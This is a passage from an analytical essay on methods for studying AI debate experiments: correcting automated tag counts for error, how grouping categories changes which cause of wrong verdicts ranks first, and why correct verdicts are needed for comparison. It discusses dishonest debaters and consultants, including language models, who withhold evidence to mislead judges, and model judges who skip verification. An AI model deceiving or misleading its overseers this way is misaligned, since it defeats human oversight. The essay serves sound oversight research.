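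6. Calculate two error rates for each tag. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of genuine cases that the tagger finds. Specificity is the share of transcripts without the tactic that it correctly leaves untagged.
7. Run the tagger on all the transcripts, correct the totals for these errors, and report the uncertainty.

A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare tactic to estimate sensitivity well. Researchers can add transcripts more likely to contain it, including some the tagger left untagged, as long as they weight the results to match the full set.

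### Correcting the totals

Suppose a tactic really occurs in a share p of transcripts. The tagger will find most of those cases and wrongly tag some of the others, so

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The errors can change which tactic appears more common, as in this invented example:

| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 10% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
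| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Correctly tagged | 9% | 9% |
| Wrongly tagged | 9% | 0.85% |
| Observed share | 18% | 9.85% |

Tactic B is more common, but the tags make tactic A look almost twice as common. The tagger correctly finds each tactic in 9% of transcripts, so nearly all of the difference in tag counts comes from false alarms. Half of the tags for tactic A are wrong, even though the tagger labels 90% of transcripts correctly. When a tactic is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce a large share of wrong tags, because it applies to the many transcripts that don't contain the tactic.

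Rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

p = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 10%, for tactic A and (0.0985 − 0.01) / 0.59, or 15%, for tactic B. Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Researchers have to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates can change the corrected shares a lot. If people hand-coded 140 transcripts, about 126 would lack tactic A, so the 95% margin on the specificity for A would be roughly plus or minus 5 percentage points. A specificity of 0.85 instead of 0.90 would lower A's corrected share from 10% to 4%, and a specificity of 0.95 would raise it to 15%. Only about 21 transcripts would contain tactic B, so the sensitivity for B could plausibly be from 0.39 to 0.81,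 which puts B's corrected share between 11% and 23%. The two tactics' ranges overlap, so 140 hand-coded transcripts might not be enough to show which tactic was more common.

Precision can't replace these two rates because it depends on how common the tactic is. Only half of the tagger's tags for tactic A are correct, but 86% would be correct if the tactic occurred in 40% of transcripts. A precision figure from one set of debates can therefore be badly wrong for another.

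Correcting a difference between two groups is simpler. If the tagger has the same error rates in both, the true difference is the observed difference divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). In *Commercial Persuasion*, models instructed to persuade hedged about other books 55 percentage points more often than about sponsored ones. If the reference includes only tags that both people applied, sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 46/53, or 0.87, so the corrected difference is about 63 points. If a tag from either person is enough, specificity rises to 46/47 and the corrected difference falls to 56 points. The researchers' conclusion holds either way, but a conclusion based on a smaller difference might depend on how they settled the six disputed descriptions.

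The tagger's error rates may also differ between groups. Suppose a tactic occurs in 10% of debates whether or not the judge gets them right, and the tagger finds 90% of cases. If its specificity is 0.95 for debates with correct verdicts and 0.85 for those with wrong ones, perhaps because its input includes the verdict, it will tag the tactic in 13.5% of the first group and 22.5% of the second. The tactic would seem to mislead judges even though it is unrelated to their errors. Hand-coding a sample from each group would reveal the problem. The same problem can affect comparisons between debating models, or between models and people.

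Researchers can also correct the total without calculating sensitivity and specificity. They hand-code a random sample of the transcripts, subtract the human share from the tagger's share in that sample, and subtract this difference from the tagger's share in the full set. In the 75 book descriptions, the models tagged active hedging in 29 and both people tagged it in 22, so the correction would be 7/75, or about 9 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference, a newer method, builds on this idea and gives confidence intervals that reflect both the size of the hand-coded sample and the tagger's errors.

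## How the choice of categories changes which cause or tactic comes first

Correcting a tagger's errors makes the count for each tag more accurate, but researchers still have to decide which tags to count together and what to divide the counts by. These decisions can change which cause of error comes first, even if the labels stay the same.

### Regrouping the New York tags

In the debates that Michael and colleagues tagged, the most common tag was poor use of evidence by the honest debater, which applied to 11 of the 24 debates with wrong verdicts. But 33 of the 58 tags on those 24 debates describe judge errors. Someone deciding whether to train debaters or judges could choose debaters based on the most common tag, or judges based on the combined number of judge errors.

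| Family | Tags | Share of all tags | Wrong debates with at least one such tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 33 | 57% | 9 to 24 (38–100%) |
| Honest debater | 19 | 33% | 11 to 19 (46–79%) |
| Data | 3 | 5% | 3 (13%) |
| Subtle | 3 | 5% | 2 or 3 (8–13%) |

The last column is mostly ranges because the paper doesn't show which tags occurred together. For the honest debater, the low end assumes that every debate with one of the other three tags also had poor evidence use, and the high end assumes that no debate had more than one of the four. For the judge, all 33 tags could fall on the nine debates with an inattentive judge or be spread over all 24. The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the published figures whether judges or honest debaters made mistakes in more debates.

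In their abstract, Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, but that figure covers only poor use of evidence. If lies, confusing arguments and failures to answer the opponent also count as the honest debater's mistakes, the share could be as high as 79%.

Shares of tags have a different problem because they give more weight to debates with more tags. Suppose the honest debater uses evidence poorly in two debates, and in one of them the judge also misreads the question, ignores an argument and stops too soon. Judge errors are then three of the five tags, or 60%, although the honest debater made a mistake in both debates and the judge in only one. Giving each debate a total weight of one, divided among its tags, would avoid this, but the paper does not include the tags for each debate.

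Merging tags can also change the order of causes. In the table from New York, stopping after one round (25%) ranks below being misled by intuition (29%). In their introduction, Michael and colleagues combine early stopping with last-minute swings and report that judges ended the session too early in 33% of mistakes, so the combined error ranks above intuition.

A different merger could change which tag comes first. Khan and colleagues define inattentiveness as misreading the debate or failing to notice key evidence. If the New York coders had used a tag that broad and had included judges who misread the question, the tag would have applied to 9 to 13 debates. At 12 or 13, it would have been more common than poor evidence use.

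Splitting a tag into narrower ones can change which tag comes first. "Poor evidence use" covers at least two faults, since a debater can miss the decisive quote or waste space by repeating an old one. If the New York coders had tagged these faults separately, and neither tag had applied to more than eight debates, judge inattentiveness would have come first with nine. The 2024 result is less sensitive to splitting. Poor evidence use applied to 38 of 57 wrong debates, so if coders divided those debates between two narrower tags, one would still apply to at least 19, and no other tag applied to more than 15.

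The tag for poor evidence use also stays first in 2024 if coders excuse honest debaters when no debater could have done better. In 15 wrong debates, the coders noted that quotes could hardly prove the correct answer. Even if all 15 had the tag, removing it from them would leave 23 debates with it.

### Why judge errors fell from 57% to 19% of tags

In the debates that Khan and colleagues tagged, honest-debater errors make up 61 of the 104 tags and judge errors make up 20. Honest-debater errors are also more common when counted by debate, however the tags overlap, because at least 38 of the 57 wrong debates had an honest-debater error and at most 20 had a judge error.

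Both teams drew their questions from the same dataset but had different rules, debaters, judges, coders and codebooks. Leaving out tags can remove some of these differences.

| Tags included | Judge errors, New York debates | Judge errors, 2024 debates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tags | 33 of 58 (57%) | 20 of 104 (19%) | 38 points |
| All except the two timing errors | 25 of 50 (50%) | 20 of 104 (19%) | 31 points |
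| Only tags in both codebooks | 16 of 34 (47%) | 17 of 83 (20%) | 27 points |
| Tags in both, except "misled by intuition" | 9 of 27 (33%) | 14 of 80 (18%) | 16 points |

Judges in the later study could not stop early because every debate had three rounds. Leaving out the timing errors narrows the 38-point gap by only 7 points. Comparing only the six debate tags that appear in both codebooks narrows it by another 4. The changes to the list of tags explain less than a third of the gap, unless coders in 2024 moved some of the missing errors into the shared tags.

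"Misled by intuition" accounts for another 11 points. It applied to 29% of wrong debates in New York and 5% in 2024, a difference that would occur by chance only about one time in 165. The definition also changed, since the 2024 version no longer requires the dishonest debater to have appealed to the judge's intuition.

The new definition should have made the tag more common, because it covers the cases the old one did, in which a debater exploited the judge's false intuition, and adds those in which the judge relied on a false intuition without encouragement. Something else must have lowered the figure. One possible reason is that debaters in New York saw the judge's probabilities and comments after every round, so they could learn what the judge was inclined to believe and build on it, whereas debaters in the static debates of 2024 never heard from the judge. The New York coders may also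 have applied the tag whenever a debater appealed to intuition, without checking whether the appeal had misled the judge.

The last 16 points could be due to chance, since they rest on 9 tags in one study and 14 in the other. But there is also good reason to expect a real difference, because Khan and colleagues screened their judges before the final test, while the New York team kept all of its judges, whose accuracy varied a lot. Its two best judges were right in all 36 of the debates they judged, and every judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. The other half probably made most of the mistakes, and similar screening might have removed many of the careless mistakes.

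The debaters changed as well. When GPT-4 debated in the New York experiment, judges rated how well it answered its opponent at 1.6 out of 5 and its evidence at 2.2, compared with 2.5 on both for people. About 35% of the material it quoted in debates was repeated, against 3% for people. The honest-debater tags describe these faults, so replacing people with language models should raise that family's share even if the judges stay the same. GPT-4-Turbo may have been better in 2024, but the coders still listed repeated quotes as a common problem.

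Researchers could isolate the effect of the debaters by tagging the 87 New York debates in which GPT-4 argued both sides. Judges were wrong in about 19 of them. The rules and most of the judges were the same as in the debates between people, so if honest-debater errors made up a much larger share than in those debates, the debaters would probably be the cause. To measure the effect of the codebooks, new coders could apply each one to both sets of debates.

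### One invented debate under seven schemes

Coders who agree about everything that happened in a debate can still blame different people for the result. The following invented debate is an example.

The question is why a lighthouse was dark on the night of a shipwreck. The correct answer is that the keeper put out the lamp on purpose, and the wrong answer is that he had run out of oil. In the story, the oil can beside the lamp is empty, but the next sentence mentions two full barrels in the cellar. The dishonest debater quotes the sentence about the can and leaves out the barrels. The honest debater quotes a line suggesting someone had bribed the keeper, but doesn't mention the barrels either. The judge does not ask whether there was oil elsewhere. After three rounds, the judge decides an empty can is better evidence than a possible bribe and picks the wrong answer.

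| Scheme | Most likely label | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano | Misleading implications | Dishonest debater |
| Michael and colleagues | Suboptimal evidence use | Honest debater |
| Khan and colleagues | Suboptimal evidence use | Honest debater |
| Kenton and colleagues | Honest debater argues poorly, or dishonest debater steers an inattentive judge | Depends on the coder |
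| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Shortcut | Judge |
| Liu and colleagues | Reasoning from physical evidence, with none of the four tactics | Nobody |
| Smith and colleagues | No false claim | Nobody |

The New York codebook defines inattentiveness as missing a clear argument by the honest debater, and the honest debater made no argument about the barrels. Neither that codebook nor the 2024 codebook has a tag for a judge who fails to ask a useful question in a debate. Both have a tag for failing to extract evidence, but it applies only to evidence from a dishonest consultant.

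The "shortcut" category fits awkwardly because the researchers wrote it for judges who could see the whole problem and check the answer themselves. A judge who cannot read the story must rely on what the debaters quote, so a strict coder could apply the label to almost every verdict, right or wrong.

Suppose the same dishonest speaker quotes the same sentence to the same judge in a consultancy, where there is no honest debater. Under both the New York and 2024 codebooks, the coder would record that the judge could not extract key evidence, and file this as a judge error. The dishonest speaker has done the same thing in both sessions, so the blame moves from the honest debater to the judge only because the honest debater is absent.

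Either debater or the judge could have prevented the wrong verdict in the debate by quoting one more sentence or asking one more question. Dividing the blame for such a failure into percentages makes little sense. A codebook could instead record what each participant did: the dishonest debater withheld a passage, the honest debater did not supply it, and the judge did not ask for it. Researchers could then count how often all three happened together, and how often a change by just one participant would have been enough to change the outcome.

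In real consultancies, a single decision about blame can greatly change the judge's share of the errors. In New York, 32 of the 42 tags on wrong consultancies (76%) were judge errors. If the 13 tags for failing to extract evidence are assigned to the dishonest consultant instead, as the wording of the abstract suggests, the judge's share falls to 45%. In the 2024 table, the same change lowers the judge's share from about 79% to 25% and raises the dishonest consultant's from zero to 54%.

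Khan and colleagues themselves give a reason to make that change. They point out that when a consultant shows no evidence for the other answer, the judge can hardly tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. Asking may not help, because a dishonest consultant could reply that the text contains no such evidence, as participants noted in feedback sessions during the New York experiment. A judge who asks the right question, gets that answer and then guesses wrongly may not have made an avoidable mistake.

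When the judge of a proposer-critic debate accepts a wrong solution, the critic can be partly responsible. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the Gemini judge endorsed a wrong solution in 10 of 120 debates, and so did the Gemini critic. The published totals don't show whether these were the same ten puzzles. If they were, a table of judge errors would attribute all ten failures to the weak judge, even though the stronger proposer and critic had both endorsed the solution.

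### The debates that judges got right

Both error tables leave out the debates with correct verdicts, so neither can show whether an error cause was more common when the judge was wrong. For example, 24 of the 154 New York debates had wrong verdicts. If coders found a tactic in 12 of those 24, they would also need to know how often it appeared in the other 130 to tell whether it was more common in debates with wrong verdicts.

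| Correct debates with the tactic | Error rate with the tactic | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 65 of 130 | 12 of 77 (16%) | 12 of 77 (16%) |
| 13 of 130 | 12 of 25 (48%) | 12 of 129 (9%) |
| 104 of 130 | 12 of 116 (10%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

In the top row, the tactic is unrelated to errors. In the middle row, judges are wrong about five times as often when it occurs. In the bottom row, they do better when it occurs. A team that reads only the debates that judges got wrong would report the tactic in 50% of them in all three cases.

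In general, if e is the overall error rate, w is the share of wrong debates with the tactic and r is the share of correct debates with it, then

error rate with the tactic = e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

The tables from 2023 and 2024 provide e and w but not r. To estimate r, researchers could code a random sample of correct debates, perhaps two for each wrong one, much as epidemiologists compare patients with a sample of healthy people. If the coders did not know which verdicts were wrong, hindsight would affect both groups equally.

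Comparing debates with correct and incorrect verdicts works only for tags that could apply to both. An honest debater can waste quotes or ignore the opponent and still win. But "misled by intuition" and "cannot extract key evidence" partly describe the failure, so coders would rarely apply them to a correct verdict. To allow the comparison, a codebook would have to describe only the conduct, such as "the consultant left out a passage that supports the other answer".

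Some comparisons require no coding, such as whether judges who stopped after one round made more errors. The software recorded the number of rounds, so anyone with the data can check. Six of the New York debates that judges got wrong ended after one round. If about 38 of the 154 debates ended that early, judges who stopped after one round were wrong as often as everyone else. If only 15 did, they were wrong 40% of the time. Even a high error rate would need careful interpretation, because judges may stop early for reasons that also affect their accuracy, such as boredom or a misleadingly simple question.

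Michael and colleagues' ratings could also serve as a comparison, because participants gave them after every session, whether the judge was right or wrong. Besides the ratings that correspond to tags, debaters rated how accurately each side represented the story, and both debaters and judges rated how far each side argued about facts or about the meaning of words. These ratings cover the dishonest debater too. Hindsight could still distort the comparison, since a debater who has just lost may find more fault with the judge's reasoning than a winner would, even if the reasoning was equally good.

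Two later studies coded correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, and both show why this matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the reviewer found that the gpt-oss judge had not verified the solution in any of its wrong debate verdicts, and labelled 94% of these errors as shortcuts. But the judge had also failed to verify the solution in 69% of its correct verdicts, so shortcuts can't be assumed to have caused nearly every error. If the reviewed transcripts were typical, about 23% of the judge's unverified verdicts were wrong, not much more than the 17% for all its verdicts.

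The same label is more informative in other conditions. In consultancies, about 44% of the gpt-oss judge's unverified verdicts were wrong by the same calculation. The larger Qwen judge verified 98% of its correct verdicts in debates, so an unverified verdict would be a strong sign of error. Even if only half of its errors were unverified, about three-quarters of its unverified verdicts would be wrong.

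A judge can also reach a correct verdict despite judging badly. The reviewer called 30–75% of the smaller Qwen judge's correct rejections "lucky", meaning that the judge had not done the work to justify them. A team that tagged only wrong verdicts would miss these cases, although the same habit might lead to an error on another problem.

The explanations that human judges gave Liu and colleagues are an example. Of the 242 coded explanations, 129 came with a correct verdict and 113 with a wrong one. These counts are inferred from the published accuracy for each code.

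| Main reasoning | Share of wrong verdicts | Share of correct verdicts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to commit the crime | 48% | 29% | 59% |
| Suspicious behaviour | 24% | 9% | 71% |
| Physical evidence | 12% | 33% | 23% |

Reasoning about opportunity accounts for the most wrong verdicts, twice as many as suspicious behaviour, partly because judges used it more often. The order reverses when correct verdicts are also counted, because judges who relied on suspicious behaviour were wrong at a higher rate.

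The gap between 59% and 71% could be due to chance, and neither figure is evidence that the reasoning caused the errors. Judges relied on opportunity and behaviour especially often in the two stories with the lowest accuracy, where they might have gone wrong whatever they considered. Researchers can use a comparison group to check whether a tag is associated with errors, but they still have to compare similar cases.

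### Most frequent, most effective or most often noticed

A "dominant" tactic can be the one debaters use most, the one that changes the most verdicts when they use it, or the one people notice most. Each requires different data to measure, and no debate study has measured all three.

| Meaning | Data needed | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | Tags on debates where debaters chose their own tactics | Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues counted error causes, and poor evidence use came first in debates |
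| Most effective | Verdicts on comparable debates with and without the tactic | Liu and colleagues found no evidence of a difference among four tactics |
| Most often noticed | Judges' own labels, compared with tactics known to be present | Liu and colleagues found that judges identified verbosity most often |

The top row is about error causes, not tactics. None of these studies shows which tactic dishonest debaters use most often. The OpenAI team did not count tactics, the two error tables have no family for them, and Liu and colleagues planted each of their four tactics in the same number of debates.

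In the 2026 results, verbosity has both the largest estimated effect and the highest recognition rate, but only its lead in recognition is clear. The wording of the questionnaire probably contributed to that lead.

Recognising a tactic and resisting it may be different skills. Liu and colleagues asked judges how familiar they were with identifying biases. Familiarity with the planted bias made no difference to how often they sided with the debater who used it.

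To estimate how many verdicts a tactic changes, researchers have to multiply how often debaters use it by how much it raises the error rate. Suppose dishonest debaters use one tactic in 60% of debates and it raises the error rate by 3 percentage points, while they use another in 10% of debates and it raises the error rate by 15 points. The common tactic causes 1.8 extra errors per 100 debates and the rare one causes 1.5, so eliminating the common one would prevent more errors even though the rare one is five times as effective when used. If training made debaters favour whatever works, the rare tactic could soon cause more errors than the common one.

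A tactic's "effect" can mean a shift towards the debater who uses it, as in the main estimate from 2026, or a fall in accuracy. In ordinary debates, a persuasive tactic lowers accuracy only if it helps dishonest debaters more than honest ones. If honest debaters use it more often or more skilfully, it could win many verdicts and still raise accuracy.

### Using the tables to improve debates

The 2023 and 2024 tables look better when read for their original purpose. Michael and colleagues tagged wrong verdicts to learn how to make debate more accurate, and for that purpose it may be most useful to group the verdicts by remedy instead of by fault.

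| Possible remedy | New York tags it addresses | Number of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stopping rule | Ended too early, last-minute swing | 8 |
| Train or select judges | Inattentiveness, misled by intuition, misinterpreted question, overweights style, bias/pathos | 25 |
| Improve debaters | All four honest-debater tags | 19 |
| Choose better questions | Bad question, focuses on semantics, implicit answer | 6 |

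Changing the stopping rule addresses far fewer tags than training judges, but it takes almost no effort. A designer can reasonably start there without knowing exactly how often early stopping causes errors or whether it is the leading cause. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three partly for this reason. In a later survey of 16 of their judges, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Accuracy in debates was 88%, up from 84% in New York, but so much else had changed that it is impossible to say whether the new rule helped.

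The tags are not the only sign that evidence matters in these debates. In the same survey, 81% of the judges said they relied mostly on quotes. Khan and colleagues also varied what debaters could give a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Accuracy fell when debaters could give only arguments, and it was much higher with quotes alone than with both. The judge was a model, and the result does not show how many human errors came from poor quotes. But it supports the advice that follows from the table, to help honest debaters find better quotes.

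In consultancies, the judge's failure to obtain hidden evidence is the most common tag on wrong verdicts in both studies, and it stays first under almost any recoding of the tables. It applies to 13 of 25 wrong verdicts in New York and 77 of 104 in 2024. Attributing the failure to the consultant instead of the judge would not change these counts. Merging the next two tags in New York would produce a category of at most 11, and merging all the other tags in 2024 would produce one of at most about 66.

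The count still includes only failures, and dishonest consultants presumably also hid evidence in many of the consultancies that judges got right. Comparing consultancy with debate partly makes up for this. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote what the dishonest side leaves out, and judges in both studies were wrong less often in debates. But an opponent also does other things, such as pointing out bad reasoning, so hidden evidence may not explain the whole difference.
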